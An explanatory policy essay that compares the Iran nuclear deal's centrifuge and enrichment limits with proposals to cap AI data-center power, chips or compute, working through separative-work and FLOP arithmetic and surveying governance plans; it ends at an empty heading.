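# Uranium enrichment limits as a precedent for capping AI data-center power

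## What centrifuges and data centers are measured in

Uranium enrichment limits cap a country's ability to concentrate uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. They are meant to keep a civil fuel program from becoming a quick route to a bomb. The best-known example is the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the JCPOA, or Iran deal), which restricted Iran's use of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would put a similar ceiling on computing. One option is a power cap, a limit in megawatts on the electricity that AI data centers may draw or be built to draw. How well enrichment limits serve as a precedent for a power cap depends a good deal on units, because centrifuge limits and power caps apply to different kinds of quantities.

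Iran concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It accepted limits on its enrichment capacity and its stock of enriched uranium, and the other parties lifted nuclear-related sanctions in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material, verified Iran's compliance. A Joint Commission of the deal's parties settled technical questions and disputes. Under the European External Action Service's *Annex IV*, the part of the deal that set up the Commission, it met quarterly, made most decisions by consensus, and had to approve any new type of centrifuge before Iran could build a prototype for mechanical testing. The text in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015) states that the deal's measures "should not be considered as setting precedents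 for any other state". The United States withdrew in May 2018, the IAEA reported Iranian breaches from 2019, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, according to the European External Action Service's *NUCLEAR AGREEMENT*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* describes the deal as effectively no longer in force.

### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses, behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by mass. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the difference in mass at 1.27%. Plants first convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Inside a centrifuge, the heavier molecules collect near the outer wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235.

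A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uranium Enrichment* explains that the richer stream from each machine feeds the next stage up, while the poorer stream returns to the stage below. Enriched uranium, the product, leaves at one end of the cascade, and depleted uranium, known as tails, leaves at the other.

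Most power reactors use fuel containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both. To reach a higher concentration, an operator passes the gas through more stages or feeds enriched uranium back in. The IAEA's safeguards glossary classifies uranium below 20% as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high-enriched, but this threshold exists for accounting and inspection, not because the technology changes there.

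### Separative work

To compare plants, engineers need a measure of how much separating a machine does, regardless of the gas it receives. The degree of enrichment doesn't work because it depends on the feed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* recounts that the physicist Paul Dirac took up the problem in 1941 and gave each batch of uranium a "value" based on how far its isotopes are already sorted. The work a machine does is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in.

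The standard unit is the separative work unit, or SWU. For a product of mass P, tails of mass W and feed of mass F, with uranium-235 fractions x_P, x_W and x_F:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. All masses are in kilograms. Because a plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, the masses satisfy two balance equations: F = P + W for total uranium, and F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W for uranium-235.

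Take one kilogram of uranium at 3.67%, an ordinary grade of reactor fuel and the highest concentration that the Iran deal allowed. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves 0.3% in the tails. The balance equations give 8.20 kg of feed and 7.20 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 3.03 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so

SWU = (1 × 3.03) + (7.20 × 5.77) − (8.20 × 4.87) ≈ 4.7

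before rounding the inputs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* has a close neighbor of this result, 4.3 SWU for a kilogram at 3.5% with the same tails.

The product has a lower value per kilogram than the feed because 3.67% is closer to an even mixture than 0.711% is. The tails gain value because they are now purer uranium-238, and the formula counts this as part of the plant's work. The work needed for a kilogram of fuel therefore depends partly on how far the operator chooses to strip the tails. Stripping them down to 0.2% reduces the natural uranium needed to 6.8 kg but raises the work to about 5.8 SWU. Commercial plants routinely adjust this balance according to the relative prices of uranium and enrichment.

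Governments watch fuel plants closely because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into reaching fuel-grade enrichment. By the formula, a kilogram at 90% takes roughly 193 SWU to produce from natural uranium, again with 0.3% tails. About 140 SWU, nearly three quarters of the total, go into reaching 3.67%, if the operator sends the leftovers of the later stages back to the start once they have fallen to natural concentration. The later stages take little work because so little material remains to process. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel but only 5.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

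Fueling a power reactor also takes far more total enrichment work than making a bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson compared the two shortly before the Iran nuclear deal in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. A year's fuel for a typical 1,300-megawatt reactor takes about 120,000 separative work units (SWU), while enough high-enriched uranium for one bomb, containing 25 kg of uranium-235, takes about 5,000. A plant just large enough to fuel one reactor could therefore enrich enough uranium for about 24 bombs a year.

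Centrifuge capacity is measured in SWU per year and varies greatly by model. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) puts Iran's first-generation IR-1 at about 0.8 SWU per year and cites expert estimates of 3 to 4 for the IR-2m and IR-4. Iranian officials claim 10 for the IR-6 and 20 to 24 for the IR-8. European commercial machines produce 40 to 100. The number of centrifuges is therefore not enough to determine total capacity, since a thousand of them might provide 800 SWU per year or more than 50,000.

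Even the rating of a single centrifuge model can be disputed. Heinonen and Henderson reported that Washington credited the IR-1 with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per year in its calculations, while Tehran used 0.66. For 5,000 machines, the total is 3,300 SWU per year at Tehran's rating and up to 5,000 at Washington's.

### From megawatts to computing

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Most of the computing happens on specialized chips, which operators pack tightly together so the chips can exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, one standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The electricity ends up as heat, which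 additional equipment has to carry outdoors.

A data center's megawatts can therefore refer to several things. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organization estimates the computing at each site, works outward in layers:

- The AI chips themselves draw power, and so do the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same servers.
- Other computing equipment on the site adds about 14% to the servers' draw. The sum is the IT power, the part of the supply that reaches the computers.
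- Cooling, losses in the power supplies and lighting come on top. Total facility power at full load is typically 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others.

Engineers call the ratio in the last item power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI uses its peak value, which is the facility's full capacity divided by that of the computers. Companies more often publish a yearly average, which tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. A cap of "100 megawatts" would have to specify which of these figures it limits.

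Whether a cap counts total site power or only IT power matters even when the chips are identical. Suppose a site may draw 100 megawatts in total and its operator fills it with Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses Nvidia's server specifications to put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other equipment brings this to about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. If the site's total power is 1.4 times its IT power, about 71 megawatts reach the computers, enough for about 48,000 chips. If better cooling lowers that ratio to 1.2, about 83 megawatts reach them, enough for about 56,000 chips, or 8,000 more under the same cap.

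To get from power to computing, multiply four things:

computing done = IT power × operations per joule × time × utilization

The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying IT power in watts by operations per joule gives the site's top speed in FLOP per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips sustain on a real job. It is always below 100% because the chips spend some time waiting for data or idle after faults.

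Each H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, the number format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is about 1.3 × 10^12 operations per joule. The operator with 48,000 chips can therefore do at most about 9.5 × 10^19 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilization, the chips would complete about 3.3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 model took around 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take these chips about 150 days.

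Few large sites contain only H100s. To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides a site's total speed by that of one H100:

H100-equivalents = total peak FLOP per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100s. The unit measures a chip's capacity, roughly as a SWU rating measures a centrifuge's.

### Machines, capacity, output and stock

Arguments about enrichment and about AI both run together four quantities that are worth keeping apart.

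| Quantity | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Number of centrifuges of each model | Number of chips of each model |
| Capacity: what the machines could do in a given time if run fully | SWU per year | FLOP per second, or H100-equivalents |
| Output: what they have in fact produced | Enriched uranium, in kilograms at a stated concentration | Trained models, sized by the FLOP spent on them |
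| Stock: output kept from earlier work | Enriched uranium in store | Saved models that a developer can train further |

The number of machines, their capacity and their output can change separately. By August 2013, Iran had installed six large cascades of IR-2m centrifuges at its Natanz plant, but it did not use them to enrich uranium, as Voûte and Lincy describe. The cascades added to Iran's machines and capacity but not to its output. Idle chips likewise add to a data center's capacity but not to its output.

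The IAEA's "inventory", the nuclear material present at a site at a given time, corresponds to stock. Despite its name, "annual throughput" measures capacity rather than output, because it is defined as the amount a facility could ship in a year when working at nominal capacity.

The table pairs chips with centrifuges. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes international institutions for AI, likens training to enrichment but pairs chips with uranium, on the ground that each is a key input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. That pairing makes sense for controlling supply, since an exporter can withhold chips much as it can withhold uranium. It works less well for a cap. Enrichment uses up its feed, and the 8.2 kg in the example above leave the plant as product and tails. A chip is more like a centrifuge, because it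 has a speed and can be used again after a training run ends.

### An input and a measure of work

The table does not include megawatts. A SWU rating measures the work a machine does, while megawatts measure the power it draws. The work a machine gets from a given amount of power depends on its efficiency.

Separative work and energy use are easy to confuse, partly because they are proportional as long as the technology stays the same. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, points out that separative work is proportional to the volume of material flowing through an ideal cascade, and hence to the energy and capital required. The World Nuclear Association even describes the separative work unit (SWU) as indicating energy input. That is a fair shorthand within one enrichment process, but it fails when the process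 changes. By the association's own figures, gaseous diffusion, the older method, in which pumps force the gas through porous barriers, takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while a modern centrifuge plant takes about 50.

If a treaty limited an enrichment plant to one megawatt of electricity, the plant could use up to 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year. With diffusion, that would produce about 3,500 SWU, less than Heinonen and Henderson's figure for a single bomb. With modern centrifuges, it would produce about 175,000 SWU, enough for 35 bombs. An inspector reading the meter would see no difference between the two.

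Power would also have been a poor choice of limit in Iran because centrifuges need so little of it. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a plant doing 5,000 SWU a year draws just under 30 kilowatts on average, less than a third of what one rack of AI chips draws. Iran's older machines may well have been less efficient than a modern commercial plant, but they would have to use several times as much electricity to match the rack. Analysts of enrichment accordingly treat electricity separately. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* lists the number of centrifuges needed to make a given quantity in a given time as one factor and the electrical energy to run them as another. The Iran deal stated its main limit as the capacity of a number of IR-1 machines.

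A power cap on data centers is therefore the counterpart of the imaginary one-megawatt enrichment treaty. In the computing equation, it fixes IT power, or something close to it, and leaves operations per joule free to rise. Megawatts work as well as any other unit while every site uses the same chips, but once better chips arrive, the same allowance covers more computing. The closest AI counterpart of a limit in SWU per year would be a limit in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents, under which each better chip would use more of the allowance. The closest counterpart of a plain centrifuge count would be a chip count, which also ignores differences in machine speed.

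The H100-equivalent is still a rougher unit than the SWU. Dirac's value function was designed to make a centrifuge's rating independent of the gas it receives, and anyone who measures the same three streams will calculate the same result. A chip's speed, however, depends on the number format it uses. Epoch AI rates chips at 8-bit precision with training in mind, and notes that chips running finished models are more likely to use a smaller format. A manufacturer could speed up one format but not the other, so two chips with the same rating for training may differ considerably when running finished models. An agreement to cap computing in H100-equivalents would therefore have to specify a format.

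## Three views of what the enrichment limits teach

The Iran deal limited Iran's centrifuges and barred it from enriching uranium above 3.67% with those it kept. Some AI proposals would likewise restrict the machines, by controlling chips and the training runs they make possible. Others would restrict how the machines are used, by letting companies keep their chips but limiting how much of the computing goes into building stronger AI. A third view is that uranium is a poor guide to computing, whichever part of the deal one copies.

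### Limiting the machines

The deal's negotiators concentrated on centrifuges because inspectors can count them and Iran would need time to build more. Centrifuges also exist before any weapon does, so a limit on them takes effect early. The usual measure of this protection is breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb with its known machines and stock. If a bomb takes 5,000 separative work units (SWU), a country with 5,000 machines doing 1 SWU a year each, and no enriched uranium in store, would need a year. With 20,000 machines it would need three months. The smaller number of machines would give other governments nine more months to respond.

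Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks AI chips suit this kind of control even better. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that frontier AI (the largest and most capable models) needs huge, visible, expensive sites and a regular supply of new chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, controls nuclear-related goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Almost no company could afford that, so regulators might need to watch only five to ten companies.

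Belfield's proposed institutions closely follow the nuclear ones. An international AI agency would fill the IAEA's role. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only states with certified AI regulation import advanced chips. Training runs that reach 10^26 total FLOP would get extra scrutiny, and Belfield expects that threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few systems. A company that passed the required checks could keep growing, so the proposal is much looser than the limit on Iran's centrifuges.

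The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing as a good basis for verification, because few companies have enough of it and inspectors could measure it in operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. To explore whether governments would accept such inspections, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the history of nonproliferation treaties, US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest inspection system that states widely adopted had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did fail, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

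Baker concludes that verifying rules on large training runs would be about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare. They would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing a data center's location seems a smaller request. However, the historical record comes from formal treaties, and the Iran deal wasn't one. Baker also doesn't propose a cap. One of his example rules would stop a training run once the model's hacking ability reached a set level, and mechanisms built into the chips would help verify compliance.

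A much stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping a group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

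The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training because a secret run on a permitted group of chips would be slow. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, sixteen chips would need about nine days to reach 10^22 operations and two and a half years to reach 10^24. But the 48,000 H100s that fit in a 100-megawatt site could reach 10^24 in a little over seven hours, so counting chips at a site of that size can't show whether its operator is obeying the training limit. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, and later to rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them.

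In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) sees large amounts of computing and enriched uranium as similar because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. But he considers chips "far *more* manageable as a scarce resource than uranium", mainly because manufacturers could build controls into them. A manufacturer could design a chip to work only in a known location, or to connect only with chips on an approved list. The chip could also be made to stop after a licensed amount of work until a regulator renewed the license. Aguirre suggests that this amount could be measured in time, FLOP or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

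### Limiting what the machines do

A data center can be used to answer customers' questions or to train the next model. Advocates of limits on use see no reason to restrict the first in order to slow the second. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, has developed this approach in the most detail. Its members mainly fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. They want to slow that research and shift the computing it now uses to other work.

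Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with disclosure. An AI company would log every job on its chips, recording details such as the user, the type of chip and the number of GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the jobs by purpose. It would then publish the shares, and an independent auditor would check them. Capabilities research covers anything that helps to make AI more capable, including work that also makes it safer. The authors give an example of a company's shares before and after reallocation:

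| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company can also train new models on its exchanges with customers, so the authors add that part of customer service to the capabilities total, bringing it to 66% before reallocation and 20% after. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put something more durable in place. One candidate is the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, under which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make AI research public and delay superintelligence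 until 2040. Another is an international agreement like the one MIRI proposes.

Capping the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research doesn't cap the amount. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capabilities computing by a factor of 4.4, but once the company's total computing has grown 4.4-fold, through more chips, better chips or both, its capabilities researchers have as much as they started with. This may be acceptable for a measure intended to last about a year.

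The auditing is difficult too. Larsen and Dean concede that "capabilities" has no crisp definition and has many edge cases. The fuller web version of their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests that a company make a disclosure every two weeks, describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as non-capabilities work. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe that with extra measures auditors could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities work might really be using 21%.

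*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely only on requiring approval for large training runs. One is that nearly any such rule fails if a company can do the prohibited work on chips that nobody is watching. To verify a ban on training, auditors have to know what all the chips are doing, so even a limit on use requires an inventory of the chips.

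Lifland's other answer concerns research between training runs. If a rule delays the runs but researchers keep improving their methods, unused improvements accumulate. Progress could then come in a burst when the regulator approves a run, or a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. The unused improvements are like a stock of enriched uranium because the work already done shortens what remains. Scher and colleagues share this concern, and their draft agreement restricts some AI research as well as training.

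The AI Futures Project has its own doubts about constant shares. Its earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety, companies would have to publish the results of that research, so that any capabilities work hidden in it would help their competitors as much as themselves. But the group expected a constant percentage to gain most of its extra time while AI was still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the dangers are greater and stronger AI systems can help with safety research.

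One way to make more of the delay come later is to let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research computing as similar to such a lag or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long term.

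*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Extra computing for safety can come from either of the other two. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking the computing from customers, and taking more of it early on, lowers the chance to 51% in the model's baseline. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These figures depend heavily on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows, but they suggest that the amount of computing devoted to safety could matter more than the cap on capabilities.

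The think tank IFP would have regulators identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and limit use only when that research crosses set thresholds. Companies would then have an incentive to move computing and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely. Below the thresholds, IFP gives more weight to the economic growth, new technology and medical treatments that a slowdown would hold back.

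### The units of the proposals

Most of these proposals use FLOP, chips or shares of computing time. Megawatts appear mainly in proposals about data centers as buildings.

| Proposal | Unit | What the number controls |
|---|---|---|
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Total FLOP | Which training runs receive extra scrutiny |
| Scher and colleagues | Total FLOP; H100-equivalents | Largest training run; largest group of chips outside monitoring |
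| Larsen and Dean | Share of GPU-hours, adjusted for chip quality | Computing spent on capabilities research |
| AI Futures Project | Share of computing | Minimum spent on customers and on safety research |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Megawatts of peak load | Largest new data center |

The bill in the last row, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop construction of data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts until Congress creates a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI, according to the legal newsletter Law4Startups (*Sanders-AOC Datacenter Moratorium*). Its supporters cite warnings about AI from Elon Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, so the bill isn't only about electricity. Many local governments have also halted data-center construction (Korolov 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*),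 but generally for local reasons.

A 20-megawatt site can power roughly 10,000 H100s, depending on how much power goes to cooling. The bill would limit the size of each new site rather than total power, so a company could build several 19-megawatt sites. As the newsletter describes it, the bill applies only to construction, so owners of existing sites could still replace their chips with better ones. The Iran deal, by contrast, limited the country's total enrichment and had a rule for converting better centrifuges into a common unit.

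Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) shows why capping megawatts appeals to some campaigners. In it, Kirsten Stade presents a "Limits to AI Act", citing both the danger of losing control of AI and the energy, water and pollution involved in running it. She writes that the largest data center of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, while some now draw up to 2 gigawatts and Nvidia has announced plans for one about a hundred times the size of the 2010 site. A power cap could work well for people worried about electricity demand, because power use is itself the harm they want to limit, whatever chips it runs. The same cap could work badly for limiting what AI can do, because power is only a stand-in for computing, which is in turn a stand-in for capability.

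A ceiling on the FLOP in a training run limits how much computation the machines perform, so it is closer to a limit on enriched uranium than to one on centrifuges. Among the proposals in the table, only the 16-chip rule limits capacity in roughly the way the Iran deal did, and it applies only to chips outside monitored sites. Inside those sites, the draft agreement relies on monitoring how operators use the chips. The people who argue most directly from nuclear arms control have therefore mostly borrowed its inspections and supply controls, not its limit on total capacity.

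### The case that uranium is a poor guide

Much of the case against the comparison comes from facts that its users accept.

The amount of enrichment needed for a bomb is stable. The IAEA plans around 25 kg of uranium-235, which it calls a significant quantity, and the separative-work formula gives the effort needed to produce it. A negotiator can start from the warning time that governments want and calculate how many centrifuges to allow. AI has no equivalent figure. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They chose 10^24 FLOP as a cautious guess, which is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

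Even a correct figure would become outdated, because developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. It is as though the enrichment work needed for a bomb fell from 5,000 SWU to 2,500 and then 1,000 without any improvement in centrifuges. Baker accepts that a threshold might have to change as algorithms improve. Belfield goes further and says large algorithmic gains would weaken the case for his institutions. He says the same of progress in distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites and makes a single giant data center less necessary.

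Centrifuges and data centers also produce different things. A country that wants a second kilogram of enriched uranium has to do the work again, whereas a trained model is a file that can be copied. Aguirre observes that software costs almost nothing to reproduce and crosses borders easily, and he takes this as a reason to control hardware. A skeptic could instead conclude that centrifuge limits protect against a state that has to do its own enrichment, but chip limits do little about a state or criminal group that steals a finished model and needs only enough computing to run it.

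Permitted work is also harder to tell from prohibited work in AI than in uranium enrichment. An inspector can distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring a sample's enrichment, but no comparable measurement separates safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks a regulator would find them so hard to distinguish that it prefers compulsory publication.

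The politics also differed. Six powers negotiated limits on Iran, which already faced sanctions, and none of them accepted the same limits on its own enrichment. The kind of AI agreement Scher and colleagues want would have to begin with the United States and China restricting themselves in an industry they lead. Baker thinks states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they treat AI security as a lower priority, though he expects this could change as the risks become more pressing.

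These objections are stronger against some proposals than others. Algorithmic progress undermines both a fixed FLOP ceiling and a fixed number of chips, but it matters less to a plan that aims to gain only one year. Some of the differences also make chips easier to control than enrichment. Enrichment has no equivalent of a license that can switch a machine off remotely, and if Belfield's counts are right, advanced chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does.

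### Zero enrichment and a halt to AI

Some critics of the Iran deal thought it was a mistake to agree to any number of centrifuges. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment, and in May 2025 Steve Witkoff, the US envoy to talks with Iran, said that the United States could not allow even 1% of an enrichment capability.

The technical argument for zero enrichment is strong. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into reaching fuel grade, so a country allowed to make fuel is allowed to do most of that work. A permitted program also trains engineers and gives a state an innocent explanation for buying parts. Under a ban, any working cascade is a violation, so inspectors don't have to argue about how many machines it contains or how to rate them. A country also doesn't need its own enrichment to have nuclear power, since it can import fuel, as Iran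 has done for its reactor at Bushehr.

The difficulty is getting a country to agree. Iran has long insisted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich for peaceful purposes, and it kept installing centrifuges for years after the Security Council's demand. Supporters of the deal could reasonably answer that the practical alternative was a program with no limits.

Scher and colleagues reason about AI much as the advocates of zero enrichment reason about uranium. They believe, as they say many experts do, that future AI advances carry about a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They call that risk unacceptable and conclude that the only adequate response is to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They also think a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese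 company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

Their halt would still leave much computing in operation, because people could keep using existing AI systems, just as a country without enrichment can keep running reactors on imported fuel. But the chips that run existing AI could also train its successor, whereas imported fuel is enriched elsewhere. A halt to AI that leaves the chips running therefore needs inspectors inside the data centers, and it loses the simplicity that makes zero enrichment attractive. Destroying the chips would restore that simplicity, but people would lose far more.

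A halt can also limit how companies use their computing. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. The AI Futures Project sees two main weaknesses in this option: companies might generate training data in advance, and their human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group regards such a pause as a stopgap until more flexible rules are ready.

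### Where the views part

The supporters of these approaches disagree about how to value AI's benefits, but several of their disputes turn on facts about machines and inspections.

As chips become more efficient, a fixed power cap allows more computing. The case for a cap therefore depends on how quickly efficiency improves, and on whether the cap's supporters can accept the growth in computing or would have to keep lowering the cap.

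People also disagree about how much one can infer about output from capacity. Anyone who favors capping the number of machines has to believe that this number usefully limits what their owner can produce. In Larsen and Dean's account, two companies with identical chips could develop AI at very different speeds because they would divide their computing differently.

A chip count, an audited share and a complete ban all fail if a large hidden data center exists, so supporters of each need a way to detect one. The open questions are how large a site someone could hide, and whether auditors can tell what the chips at known sites are doing.

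The last disagreement is about how long a limit must last. Under the 15% cap proposal, a limit that holds for a year would be enough, provided that governments used the year well. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, through continuing improvements in algorithms and changes of government in both Washington and Beijing.

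## How the Iran deal counted better centrifuges

The Iran deal handled better centrifuges with two successive rules. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium only with a fixed number of its oldest model, the IR-1. Over the next three years, it could switch to better machines, but the number it could install depended on how much separative work each one did. The second rule is the closest the deal came to a performance-adjusted cap, which limits total work, so each better machine uses up more of the allowance.

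Published accounts disagree about when the change was due. The deal's technical annex, the European External Action Service's *Annex I*, counts years from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, so year 11 began on 16 January 2026. CBS News' *AP* report of July 2016 dates the change to January 2027, as does *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear program. *Updated Highlights of Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges for December 2022* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2022) has the capacity limits easing from 2025. The dates below follow the annex.

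### A fixed model and a fixed number

Paragraph 27 of the annex limits Iran's "enrichment capacity" at its main plant at Natanz to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades and in their existing layout. The limit is a number of machines, with no figure in SWU, so an inspector only had to recognize the model and count.

The deal also did not let Iran trade older centrifuges for a smaller number of better ones. Iran could not replace five IR-1s with one IR-2m, even though the swap would have slightly reduced its enrichment capacity by most estimates of the two machines. Iran could keep another 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, a second plant, but could not use them to enrich uranium.

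The layout matters because the same machines can make highly enriched uranium faster if an operator connects them differently. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, explains that the one-year breakout estimate assumed that Iran would use its existing cascades, which were poorly arranged for making highly enriched uranium, and that the IR-1 would perform as it had in the past.

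That second assumption is a weak point in any limit on the number of machines. The guide puts the IR-1's observed performance several times below its theoretical capacity, which left Iran room to improve it. The guide predicted that the deal's measuring procedure would put Iran over the limit if the IR-1 became markedly better. But the procedure that the parties adopted in January 2016 credits every IR-1 with 1.0 SWU per year without measuring any. Most analysts rated the machine below 1.0, so a modest improvement would only have brought it up to its official figure. At 0.8 SWU each, for instance, the 5,060 machines could do about 4,050 SWU per year, against an official 5,060. Any capacity above 1.0 SWU per machine would not have counted toward the limit.

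A similar rule for AI would let an operator run a set number of H100s and no other chips. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but the operator would be stuck with old chips long after better ones were on sale, so the rule would probably become harder to defend each year.

The deal contained one limit in megawatts, which applied to a reactor rather than to enrichment. Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak because the original design could have produced plutonium, the other main bomb material. The annex limits the new reactor to 20 megawatts of heat. A reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so its power is a reasonable guide to how much it can make, but the amount per megawatt depends on the fuel and the core. The negotiators therefore required uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, instead of the natural uranium planned for the old reactor, and a core designed to keep plutonium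 production low. A power cap on data centers that left operators free to choose their chips would have no equivalent of these design rules, so megawatts would be a less reliable guide to computing capacity.

### Limits on research

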